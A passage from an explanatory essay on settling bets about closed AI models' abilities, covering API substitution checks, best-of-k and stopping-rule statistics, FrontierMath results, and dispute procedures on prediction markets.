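Gao and colleagues could check Llama because Meta had published its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can generate reference outputs from a trusted copy of GPT or Claude. More recent methods often have the same limitation. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), for instance, requires the tester to run a genuine copy of the model locally.

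An outsider can still check whether an interface changes over time. Chauvin and colleagues send an API the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates, which measure how likely the model was to produce each one. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so they average them and use a relabelling test like the one above. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers. A year of hourly checks costs about $0.14 per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

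The method cannot tell a new model from new hardware. It also needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23 per cent of the endpoints reachable through the gateway OpenRouter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for log probabilities by searching for prompts on which a model is almost tied between possible next tokens, so that even a tiny change to the model can visibly alter what it writes. The researchers used this on 131 endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. For a bet, somebody has to start monitoring when the question opens, because nobody can collect the earlier outputs afterwards.

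Comparing an app with the API is harder. Collecting ten samples for each of 25 prompts takes 250 separate conversations by hand, and the app may use a system prompt and sampling settings that the tester cannot copy, in which case the outputs will differ even if the model is the same. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that several existing tests compare a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, and so flag an honest change of settings as a substitution. Grok 4's different results on the truck puzzle in the app and the API therefore do not show that xAI used two models. A close match between the app and the API would be more informative.

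A tester can check a reseller's results against the developer's own API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three closely. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's API and about 37 per cent through each of the three.

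Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which compares a service's replies to designed prompts with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the fingerprint check and three more deviated substantially. The researchers treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution, but not proof. *CertClaim* adds that an authorised variant may resemble some other model more than the one it came from, so fingerprinting can make an honest provider look dishonest. Even so, a resolver should not accept a reseller's output as evidence about a named model when the official API could have provided it.

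A provider may also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that model equality testing did no better than chance when 20 per cent of the outputs came from a reduced-precision copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that would be unusually surprising from the claimed model at any temperature, which makes partial substitution easier to distinguish from an honest change in settings. But this requires scoring each response with the claimed model, so outsiders cannot use the method on closed models. If a provider substitutes another model for 10 per cent of requests at random, ten attempts have a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent, chance of reaching it at least once.

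Secure hardware could provide much stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can certify which code and weights it is running. A developer could publish a hash of its weights without revealing them, and the hardware could certify that the running model matches it. This would not show which tools the model used unless the certificate also covered the surrounding software. Cai and colleagues found that running a model in such an environment reduced total output by less than 3 per cent when it handled many requests at once. A resolver cannot count on this evidence, however, because the developer has to offer the service.

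### The suspected chess engine

Even when a product runs the model it names, a tool may have produced the answer. In 2023 people began to suspect this of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Grant Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess at about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player. It beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 4 (which he put at 1700), lost to level 5 (2000), and never attempted an illegal move. Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, connected the model to standard chess software and lost to it, but GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making illegal moves.

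The rating was only approximate. On the Elo scale, a player rated 1800 should score about 64 per cent against an opponent rated 1700 and 24 per cent against one rated 2000. A few games are not enough to distinguish an 1800 player from a somewhat weaker or stronger one.

The puzzle got more attention in November 2024, when the blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models against Stockfish's lower settings. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that only the instruct model did well. In the Hacker News thread *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, started by crescit_eundo, one commenter suspected that OpenAI had programmed the model to win at chess and had not bothered to do the same for later models. Another thought it recognised a chess game and passed the moves to an engine.

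The level of play is some evidence against a hidden chess engine. A modern engine at full strength would easily beat Stockfish's level 5, so OpenAI would have had to weaken it deliberately. People also proposed asking the model for a move in each of 1,000 random legal positions unlike those in ordinary games. An engine would always find a legal move, so illegal moves would be strong evidence against one. A language model that had learned from normal games might make illegal moves in these positions, but one that had learned the rules well could also get a perfect score.

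Another test is to reword the prompt. An engine's move depends on the position, so its moves should be equally good however the tester words the request. In later experiments, Dynomight found that turning the task into a chat conversation made the play much worse, as Willison (2024) explains in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. With a lot of work on the prompts, Dynomight also got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the instruct model. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had already described a similar effect in ChatGPT, which was famous for illegal moves but played at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt.

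These results make it unlikely that one model simply had a chess engine attached, because prompts affected the play and a second model could nearly match it. They do not rule out all hidden help. A Hacker News user called derefr suggested that chess prompts might be silently routed to another language model trained mainly on the game, or might activate a small set of extra weights. In either case, the wording of the prompt would still affect the play. The format would also matter if an engine ran only when the prompt contained a standard game record, although GPT-4o would then need something similar. The most likely explanation is that these models learned chess from text and that the chat format hides much of the skill, but outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing what ran on OpenAI's servers.

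Uncertainty about what produced the moves would matter in a bet on whether a language model can play 1800-level chess without an engine. Customers can get chess at that level from OpenAI's API either way, so the uncertainty would not affect a bet on whether they can.

### When the identity stays uncertain

How much evidence of identity a resolver should require depends on what the question is about:

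| Subject of the question | What to require | What should raise doubts |
|---|---|---|
| A product, such as ChatGPT on a paid plan | The official app, with the plan, menu choice and date | A routing fault or outage at the time |
| A named version of a model | The snapshot name, through the developer's own API | An alias or a reseller |
| A named version available only in an app | The menu choice, a control test and the developer's confirmation | A change in the control results, or a notice that another model replied |
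| A model without tools | An API run with no tools attached, and the developer's confirmation that it adds none | Answers that the model cannot reproduce on new problems |

A control test is a fixed set of problems, separate from the ones in the bet, that the tester runs when the question opens and again on the day of the real test. If the model normally solves 90 per cent of such problems, then on a set of ten it would get seven or fewer right about 7 per cent of the time by chance, but six or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time. A score of six is a good reason to delay the real test and find out what changed. A normal score is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because two different models can do equally well on ten problems.

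If the ruling still depends on which system answered, the resolver should ask the developer which snapshot served the account at the recorded time, and whether any other model or program contributed to the reply. The developer's answer should be in writing and shared with both sides of the bet. If the developer does not answer, the resolver should attribute the result to the product rather than to a particular model.

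## How many attempts to allow, and what a failure shows

In an August post on a statistics blog, *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, Bob (2023) described teaching GPT-4 to multiply by splitting each number into hundreds, tens and ones. The model got 423 × 567 right this way. It failed with two four-digit numbers because it could not reliably add the 16 intermediate results. The post's title originally continued "but not 4-digit multiplication", but Bob removed those words when he realised he had shown only that his own prompt didn't get the model to do it.

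Bob was right to be careful, because GPT-4 could probably multiply four-digit numbers when he tested it. Four months earlier, *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, had asked for the shortest prompt that would get GPT-4 to multiply six-digit numbers with over 75 per cent accuracy. One reader reported a prompt that worked most of the time.

### What one success shows

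One valid success shows that a task is possible under the conditions of the test, but failures show only that the methods tried did not work. A question about whether a model can do something at all is therefore much easier to resolve YES than NO.

A success counts for less if the model could have guessed the answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model guessing at random has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a lucky guess is very unlikely even after many attempts.

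Selective reporting hides how rare a success was, even when the success is real. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on recent AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

The asymmetry also disappears when a question asks for reliability. After GPT-5 came out, people shared screenshots of ChatGPT claiming that "blueberry" contains three b's. A screenshot cannot show how often this happens, so Woolf (2025), in *Can modern LLMs actually count the number of b's in "blueberry"?*, ran 274 trials of the question on a range of models, with no extra instructions. Most models had a perfect score, but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong. It did just as badly through OpenAI's API, so ChatGPT's faulty router was not the cause. These failures are good evidence that GPT-5 Chat does not count letters reliably by default, but they are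 no evidence that it cannot count them, since it sometimes did.

### The arithmetic of best-of-k

A best-of-k rule counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

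Alexander's image bet allowed ten images for each of five scenes and required three scenes to come out right. If q is the chance of getting one scene right within its ten images, and the scenes are independent, the chance of winning is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly three, four and five scenes right. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three scenes out of five. The table compares the bet's rule with a stricter one that allows a single image per scene:

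| Success rate per image | One scene, ten images | Three of five scenes, ten images each | Three of five scenes, one image each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 50% |

A generator that gets 90% of its images wrong would win about 75% of the time under the bet's rule, and almost never under the stricter rule. The bet's rule is reasonable if the bettors want to know whether a generator can ever produce these scenes, but it is a poor test of whether someone who asks for one picture will get a correct one.

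GPT-4o did much better than the bet required, getting all five scenes right on the first try. A generator with a 10 per cent success rate would do that once in 100,000 tests. But even five successes in a row are compatible with a fairly modest success rate, since a generator that is right 55 per cent of the time would do it in about one test out of 20.

The formula also holds only if every task is equally hard for the model. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is still 10 per cent, but with ten attempts at each task it will solve only about 45 per cent of them, rather than the 65 per cent that the formula gives.

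### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a tester tries a puzzle ten times and the model fails every time. The probability of this is (1 − p)^10. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten straight failures put a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of 26 per cent on the model's true success rate. If the rate were higher, ten straight failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Any lower rate remains plausible, including rates high enough to matter in a bet. At 20 per cent, for example, the model would have an 89 per cent chance of solving the puzzle at least once in the next ten attempts.

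For longer runs, the bound is about 3/n. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05 becomes −np ≈ −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

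| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Ruling out a success rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 failures, which is slow to do by hand in an app. The bound applies only to the prompt, settings and tools that the tester used. Bob could have run his prompt 300 times without learning whether a different one would work.

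### Epoch AI's repeated FrontierMath runs

The largest public test of what repetition can do comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can search the web, which OpenAI had conducted and Epoch AI had graded. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once:

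| Number of runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | No data |

GPT-5's successes were concentrated on certain problems, and each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems than the one before. If it had had a 29 per cent chance on every problem, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved would level off below 50 per cent, but could not rule out that it would keep rising very slowly.

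Epoch AI then pooled these results with its other runs of various models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once, or 57 per cent. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. Epoch AI attributes this difference to web search, since some problems require adapting obscure published knowledge. When the question is whether any model can solve a problem, trying a different system or adding a tool may therefore be more useful than running the same system a thirtieth time.

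To check whether more attempts would help, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none. By the 3/n rule, its success rate on any one of these problems is probably below 3 per cent, but it may not be zero. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of getting them all right is 1 in 1,024, so the model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. With 100 attempts, its chance would be only about 9 per cent.

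Some of the failures may have been due to errors in the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. If an answer key is wrong, a model can give the correct answer every time and still score zero. A resolver who sees a model repeatedly give the same "wrong" answer should therefore check the key before doing more runs.

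### Small leads

GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems and Deep Think solved five, but Epoch AI did not consider the lead statistically significant. Both models tried the same problems, so only the problems that one solved and the other missed help show which model is better.

Totals of six and five mean that GPT-5 Pro won one more of those problems than it lost, so the split could be 1–0, 2–1, 3–2 and so on. If the two models were equally good, each such problem would be like a coin toss, and GPT-5 Pro would have exactly a 50 per cent chance of coming out ahead, whichever of these splits occurred. A 5–0 split would be more convincing, because five tosses all favour the same model only 2 times in 32, or about 6 per cent of the time.

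GPT-5 Pro's app and API runs each solved two problems that the other missed. They therefore differed on four problems, which is more than the gap between the two models' totals. Both runs solved a problem that Epoch AI noted no other model had solved, which is a better sign of ability.

A question about which model is best should either require a minimum lead or state that any lead counts. Counting any lead is a good rule for settling a bet, but the winner may not be the better model.

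### Prompt search

A search for a better prompt can quickly overturn a claim that a model cannot do something. In April 2024 Taelin, in *A::B Prompting Challenge*, offered $10,000 for a prompt that would make a language model solve A::B symbol puzzles. Taelin believed that the kind of model behind ChatGPT could not carry out long chains of rewriting steps. Somebody won under rules that allowed up to 8,000 tokens of instructions and examples but did not let the model run code.

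People also accused Taelin of changing the terms, because his first example had seven symbols and the challenge required 12. He apologised, said he had meant the shorter string only as an example, and admitted that his original statement was "absolutely wrong" for seven-symbol puzzles.

A winning prompt had to solve 45 of 50 puzzles, and people could enter as many prompts as they liked, which made it easier for a mediocre prompt to win by luck. A prompt that works 80 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of solving at least 45 of 50. If people submit 20 such prompts and each gets its own random puzzles, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. A second prize, for the cheapest prompt, required only ten correct answers out of 12, and an 80 per cent prompt would pass that test 56 per cent of the time on its first try.

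The organiser can correct for this by testing the winner again on new puzzles. A prompt that passed by luck has the same 5 per cent chance of passing again, however many entries the first round had. The same applies when someone tries ten models and reports the best.

Testing on new puzzles also protects against prompts that work only on the examples used to write them. In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, people tried to get GPT-4 to solve small word and letter puzzles that most humans would find easy. One person found a prompt that worked on the published puzzles. The puzzle-setter then tried the prompt on three unpublished puzzles, and GPT-4 solved one.

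### Hints

The same exchange shows how a tester can do part of the model's work without meaning to. One puzzle asked for a grid of letters that met several conditions, including four different letters in the corners. GPT-4 put an A in three corners and a B in the fourth, then wrote that all four were distinct. When the tester pointed out the mistake, it produced a correct grid. The tester still counted this as a failure, and the puzzle-setter agreed that the model should solve the puzzle without anyone pointing out problems.

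This is a sensible standard because finding the mistake was part of the task. On a puzzle about a sequence of 20 words, GPT-4 filled gaps with placeholders such as "unique8". It made no progress when the tester repeatedly replied that the answer was unsatisfactory, but succeeded immediately when told that "unique8" is not a word.

Even a reply as vague as "try again" is a hint if the tester sends it only after wrong answers, because it shows that the answer was wrong. Nine such messages turn a single attempt into something close to best-of-ten, with a human checking each answer. A tester can avoid this by sending the same message, such as "Please check your work", after every answer, right or wrong, and scoring only the final reply.

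Instructions written before the test are different. Bob's multiplication prompt explained a method in detail, but he could have used the same prompt for any pair of numbers. Testers should usually allow such instructions if the question is about the best anyone can get from the model, but not if it is about its default behaviour.

Later models may also succeed without the help. *LLM Mental Math* informally tested 67 models on seven multiplications, five times each. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including five for a product of two six-digit numbers. Five correct answers out of five do not establish the 75 per cent accuracy that the 2023 competition required, because a model with exactly that accuracy would get all five right 24 per cent of the time. It would take 11 correct answers in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

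### How much a larger budget changes the result

A 2026 benchmark shows how much a score can depend on effort. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected its 68 unsolved problems, all associated with Paul Erdős, and a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that each of five models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the others solved none.

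Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Astra solved three more problems, raising its total from 3 to 7 per cent of the set. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
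| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the original two problems in every attempt, and every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300. This suggests that the larger budget per attempt mattered more than repetition, although Epoch AI changed several things without testing them separately. The limit can matter on easier problems too. Only two of the six solutions to problem 74 cost less than $100, so a $100 limit might have left only those two.

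More elaborate setups don't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in an earlier test on other conjectures, neither a more capable agent nor a library of mathematical papers improved accuracy over a basic setup. A larger token budget may also appear to help more than it does. When Epoch AI gave GPT-5 ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath in 2025, its score rose from 25 to 29 per cent. But the original run had hit the token limit on only 3 per cent of the problems. Solving all of those would have added at most three points, so chance or a change in how the model paced its work must explain the rest.

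Astra also made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, between two and five at each. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including 12 that Astra had not solved in Epoch AI's tests. OpenAI's October release of proofs from its internal model accounted for many of them. The release shows how quickly a claim that no AI has solved a problem can go out of date, but it doesn't show that Astra could have solved these problems with more attempts, because the internal model is a different system.

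### A stopping rule fixed in advance

If the tester can decide when to stop, the result depends partly on the tester's patience. If one success is enough, any model with a success rate above zero will eventually pass. Requiring a percentage has a similar weakness. Suppose the required success rate is 50 per cent and the model's true rate is 40 per cent. A tester who checks the running score after every attempt and can stop at any point has an 80 per cent chance of seeing a score of 50 per cent or higher at some point.

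Testers should therefore fix the number of attempts before the test, along with the time, money or tokens allowed for each. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies four runs per problem and a million output tokens per run for its separate benchmark of open problems.

A fixed limit is useful only if the tester keeps to it when a success falls just outside it. Astra's prices were not public when Epoch AI ran the Erdős benchmark, so the software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. This gave Astra almost twice the intended budget, and it disproved the conjecture in problem 1 for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that success out of the official score and reported it separately. They acknowledged that this correction was imperfect, because Astra had seen the wrong remaining budget and might have paced its work differently. A bet on whether Astra would solve three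 problems in the benchmark run would have depended on whether that success counted.

The right number of attempts depends on which success rates the rule should let through:

| Rule | Chance of passing with a low success rate | Chance of passing with a higher success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 30 attempts | 26% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time | 96% for one that succeeds 10% of the time |
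| At least 6 in 10 | 5% for a model that succeeds 30% of the time | 97% for one that succeeds 80% of the time |
| At least 14 in 20 | 6% for a model that succeeds 50% of the time | 91% for one that succeeds 80% of the time |

The rewritten Lonpos question requires at least six successes in ten attempts. This rule separates weak models from strong ones well, but a model that solves half of all pyramids would pass 38 per cent of the time. An author who wants to exclude such a model should use the last rule, which takes twice as much work.

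For a question about whether a model can solve a type of puzzle at all, the rule could read:

> Anyone may suggest prompts until 1 June, using the published practice puzzles. The tester then chooses and publishes one prompt. From 2 June the tester runs it once on each of up to 30 new puzzles. Each attempt has a new conversation, a 30-minute limit and no feedback from the tester. The test ends at the first correct answer, which counts as a pass, or after 30 failures. If a technical fault prevents an answer, the tester may repeat that attempt twice. Attempts by other people do not count, and the tester publishes every attempt.

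Stopping at the first success is fair here because the maximum number of attempts is fixed and later failures could not change the outcome. For the same reason, a tester using the 14-in-20 rule can stop after 14 successes or seven failures. Anyone who also wants to estimate the success rate should run all the attempts. A test that stops after a correct answer on the first puzzle gives a score of 100 per cent but very little evidence of how often the model would succeed.

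## Deciding at the deadline: YES, NO, void or wait

The deadline can arrive before a careful test is complete. The tester may have finished only 12 of 30 puzzles, or the only evidence may be a screenshot from someone with early access. The resolver can then rule YES, rule NO, void the question or wait. Traders try to predict that choice, and they trade on their predictions long before the deadline.

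| Choice | What it encourages | Main risk with a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| YES on thin evidence | Producing anything that looks like a success | Selected or faked outputs settle the question |
| NO unless somebody proves YES | YES holders arrange a proper test | People with access keep a success to themselves |
| Void | The losing side looks for ambiguities | Traders stop doing research that may earn nothing |
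| Wait | Both sides look for better evidence | The developer changes or withdraws the model |

Waiting makes most sense when better evidence is expected soon, for example if the public will get access next week. The wait needs an end date, because otherwise a resolver could hold off until the side they prefer is ahead. Manifold lets its moderators wait a couple of months for an absent creator if the alternative is voiding the question.

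A resolver can also rule before the deadline. Mowshowitz does so once he knows the outcome. He sometimes rules even earlier if the market price is above 95 or below 5 per cent and he agrees with it. On a question about whether a model can do something at all, an early YES is much safer than an early NO.

### Not shown by the date, or not true by the date

A model may be able to solve a puzzle on 31 December even though nobody proves it until January. The right ruling depends on whether the criteria require the ability or the proof by the deadline. Polymarket traders had the same argument about a sale of bitcoin.

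Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. Polymarket had a contract on whether the company would sell any by 31 May. Traders had put more than $60 million through it, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). YES holders relied on the date of the sale, and NO holders on the date of the filing. Polymarket sided with the NO holders in a note that Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reproduces: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Traders challenged two proposals to settle at NO, which sent the contract to a vote, and the price of a YES share fell below 1 cent.

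YES holders had the better argument from the wording. Protos points out that the contract referred to when the sale occurred, not when the company announced it. Polymarket's reading is practical, because it lets a resolver rule the next morning without worrying about later disclosures. But if Polymarket wanted confirmation by the deadline, it should have put that in the rules before anyone traded.

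The author of a question about a closed model can choose between three wordings:

| Wording | Does proof from January count? |
|---|---|
| "Model X will be able to solve the puzzle by 31 December." | Yes, if it shows what the model could do in December |
| "Somebody will publicly show by 31 December that Model X can solve the puzzle." | No |
| "Evidence published by 31 January will show that Model X could solve the puzzle on 31 December." | Yes, until 31 January |

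The last wording usually works best because it measures the ability and still gives the resolver an end date. If the criteria are unclear, the verb is often the best guide. "Solve" and "sell" describe an event, while "demonstrate" and "announce" describe making it public. Metaculus makes the same distinction on questions about when something will happen, and uses the date on which the event met the criteria, even if staff can only establish it later.

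### How much proof is enough

If nobody has shown a success by the deadline, that is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but it is weak evidence if few people could have tested the model. As an illustration, suppose the resolver starts with a 30 per cent probability that a model can solve a puzzle. If the model is public and can solve it, there might be a 60 per cent chance that somebody would have shown a success by the deadline. When nobody has, the probability that it can solve the puzzle falls to 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15 per cent. If only a few employees have access and the chance of a public demonstration was 10 per cent, the probability falls only to about 28 per cent.

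Suppose a screenshot of a success appears, and such a screenshot is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A prior probability of 30 per cent means odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 1.29, or a probability of 56 per cent. If a stranger then gets the same result independently, and this raises the combined likelihood ratio from 3 to 20, the odds become 8.6 and the probability 90 per cent. If the stranger only reposts the screenshot, the probability stays at 56 per cent.

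Whether 56 per cent is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, a the cost of a wrong YES and b the cost of a wrong NO. Ruling YES costs a(1 − p) on average, and ruling NO costs bp. YES is therefore the better ruling when

p > a / (a + b)

| Decision | Illustrative costs | Threshold | At 56% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling a wager | Both mistakes cost the same | 50% | Pay YES | Pay YES |
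| Publishing a research claim | A false claim costs 19 times as much as a missed one | 95% | Keep testing | Keep testing, or call it likely |
| Deciding on safety precautions | A missed danger costs 9 times as much as a needless precaution | 10% | Take precautions | Take precautions |

The wager's threshold stays at 50 per cent even if one side staked much more than the other, because a wrong YES or a wrong NO gives the whole pot to the wrong person. In the safety case, the original 30 per cent justified precautions before anyone had seen a screenshot.

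A resolver who resolves YES at 56 per cent has a 44 per cent chance of being wrong, so it is better to wait if an independent test is only a week away. The ruling also depends on the resolver's starting probability. A resolver who started at 10 per cent would reach only 25 per cent after the same screenshot, and would rule NO. The question's author can remove much of this dependence by requiring a particular kind of evidence, such as one independent reproduction with a full transcript, so that traders don't have to guess how sceptical the resolver is.

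### Evidence that arrives after the deadline

Suppose a question was whether Gemini 4 Carbon could solve a certain puzzle by 31 October 2026, when only a select group had access, and a subscriber got it to do so on 12 November. If the criteria required only the ability, this would be good evidence for YES, provided that Google had not changed the model in between, which the resolver should ask Google to confirm. The result would still be good evidence if the subscriber had invented the prompt in November, because the October model would presumably have responded the same way. The date of the prompt would matter if the question was about what users had managed by 31 October.

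If a developer claims after the deadline that an internal model succeeded before it, the claim is hard to assess because outsiders cannot check the date of a private log. The developer can avoid this problem by publishing a hash of the transcript before the deadline and the transcript itself later. The hash proves that the transcript existed before the deadline, but not that the model wrote it.

A result can also turn out to be wrong after the resolver has paid. OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts after a day, and anyone who had already settled a bet based on one of them would have paid out on a faulty proof. The payment would still be right if the bet was only about whether OpenAI would publish a proof.

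Platforms differ in how readily they reopen a settled question:

| Platform | When a settled question can change |
|---|---|
| Metaculus | Staff may correct a ruling that was wrong on the information available at the time. Some questions also settle on first results and provide for a later correction. |
| Manifold | Moderators may reopen a market if the creator admits a mistake, and may correct a blatant error. |
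| Polymarket | Nobody can challenge a proposal once the system has accepted it, although the company has occasionally overruled a vote. |

Under the Metaculus rule, a retraction is a borderline case, because the ruling may have been correct given what staff knew when they made it. Metaculus also requires stronger evidence for complaints about a closed or settled question if nobody raised the problem while forecasting was open. This discourages people from saving an objection until they know they have lost.

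Polymarket's finality is harsher because traders have only two hours to dispute a proposed resolution. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, which discusses a baseball market that settled wrongly, notes that the system relies on someone being available to dispute a bad proposal.

People who bet privately can agree to hold the money for 30 days after the ruling. A retraction in that time reverses the result, and after that the ruling stands unless somebody committed fraud.

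### Who settles a dispute

A named judge is the simplest arrangement, but people often choose one too late. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As that date approached, it was unclear what "restaurant" and "regularly" meant. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an arbiter had to settle the dispute and make the wording more precise. Once a dispute has begun, each side can usually tell which judge would be likely to rule in its favor. A judge may also be unavailable, as Edwin Chen was when Alexander tried to reach him in 2024, so the terms should name a substitute.

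On Metaculus, only staff can resolve public questions. They hold no shares in the outcome, but their time is limited. According to its guide for question writers, Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Epoch AI's manual test of Deep Think took four people several days, so a capability question on Metaculus generally has to rely on a test that someone else will publish. For questions that could be among its most important 1 per cent, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, which is one or more people named as judges in the question's criteria. A council can bring in expertise that staff lack, but forecasters then have to predict its judgement as well as the model's ability.

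If a Manifold creator is inactive and the criteria are open to interpretation, three moderators can resolve the market if they all agree, and otherwise they void it. Unanimity protects traders from one moderator's unusual reading, but it makes voiding common in close cases. If three moderators each had an 80 per cent chance of favouring YES and judged independently, they would all agree only 52 per cent of the time. In practice moderators discuss the case, so they probably agree more often.

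Polymarket's process relies on money and votes. Polymarket's current rules set out these steps:

1. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses it.
2. For two hours, anyone may challenge the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market settles.
3. After a challenge, somebody makes a second proposal, which has its own challenge period.
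4. If somebody challenges that one too, both sides submit evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Holders of UMA's digital token then vote for about 48 hours. A disputed market takes four to six days in total.

According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, voters can choose NO, YES, unknown (which splits the payout equally) or too early. "Too early" is the option to wait. The question can then go back to UMA for a new answer, according to OpenZeppelin's software review, *UMA OOReporter Audit*.

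According to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*, a correct proposal usually earns $5. Someone who proposes only for the reward will therefore break even if the chance of losing the $750 bond is 5/755, or about 0.7 per cent. Hardly any disputed claim about a closed model is that certain, so proposers on such questions will probably be traders who own shares.

Many voters also have a stake. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished as Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. UMA weights votes by tokens, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets cast more than half of them. To encourage accurate voting, UMA also fines people who vote with the minority, but this gives a voter who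 believes YES is right and expects most tokens to go to NO a reason to vote NO.

These findings show that voters have the opportunity and the motive to favour the outcome they have bet on, but not how often they do. The foundation that oversees UMA says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket says only 0.2 per cent of its contracts go to a vote. A voter who calls himself Scout admitted to Mint that he routinely bet on disputes he was voting on. He argued that voters without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research. He may be right about the effort, and checking the transcripts of an AI test takes much longer than that. But a voter with a stake who studies the evidence closely still has a reason to misreport it.

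Polymarket also planned to introduce software for new markets on 2 November 2026 that can take results from UMA, the data service Chainlink and other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). An automatic feed could help with questions that depend on a published leaderboard, but a person would still have to decide whether a result achieved with a script's help counts.

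### Language models as judges

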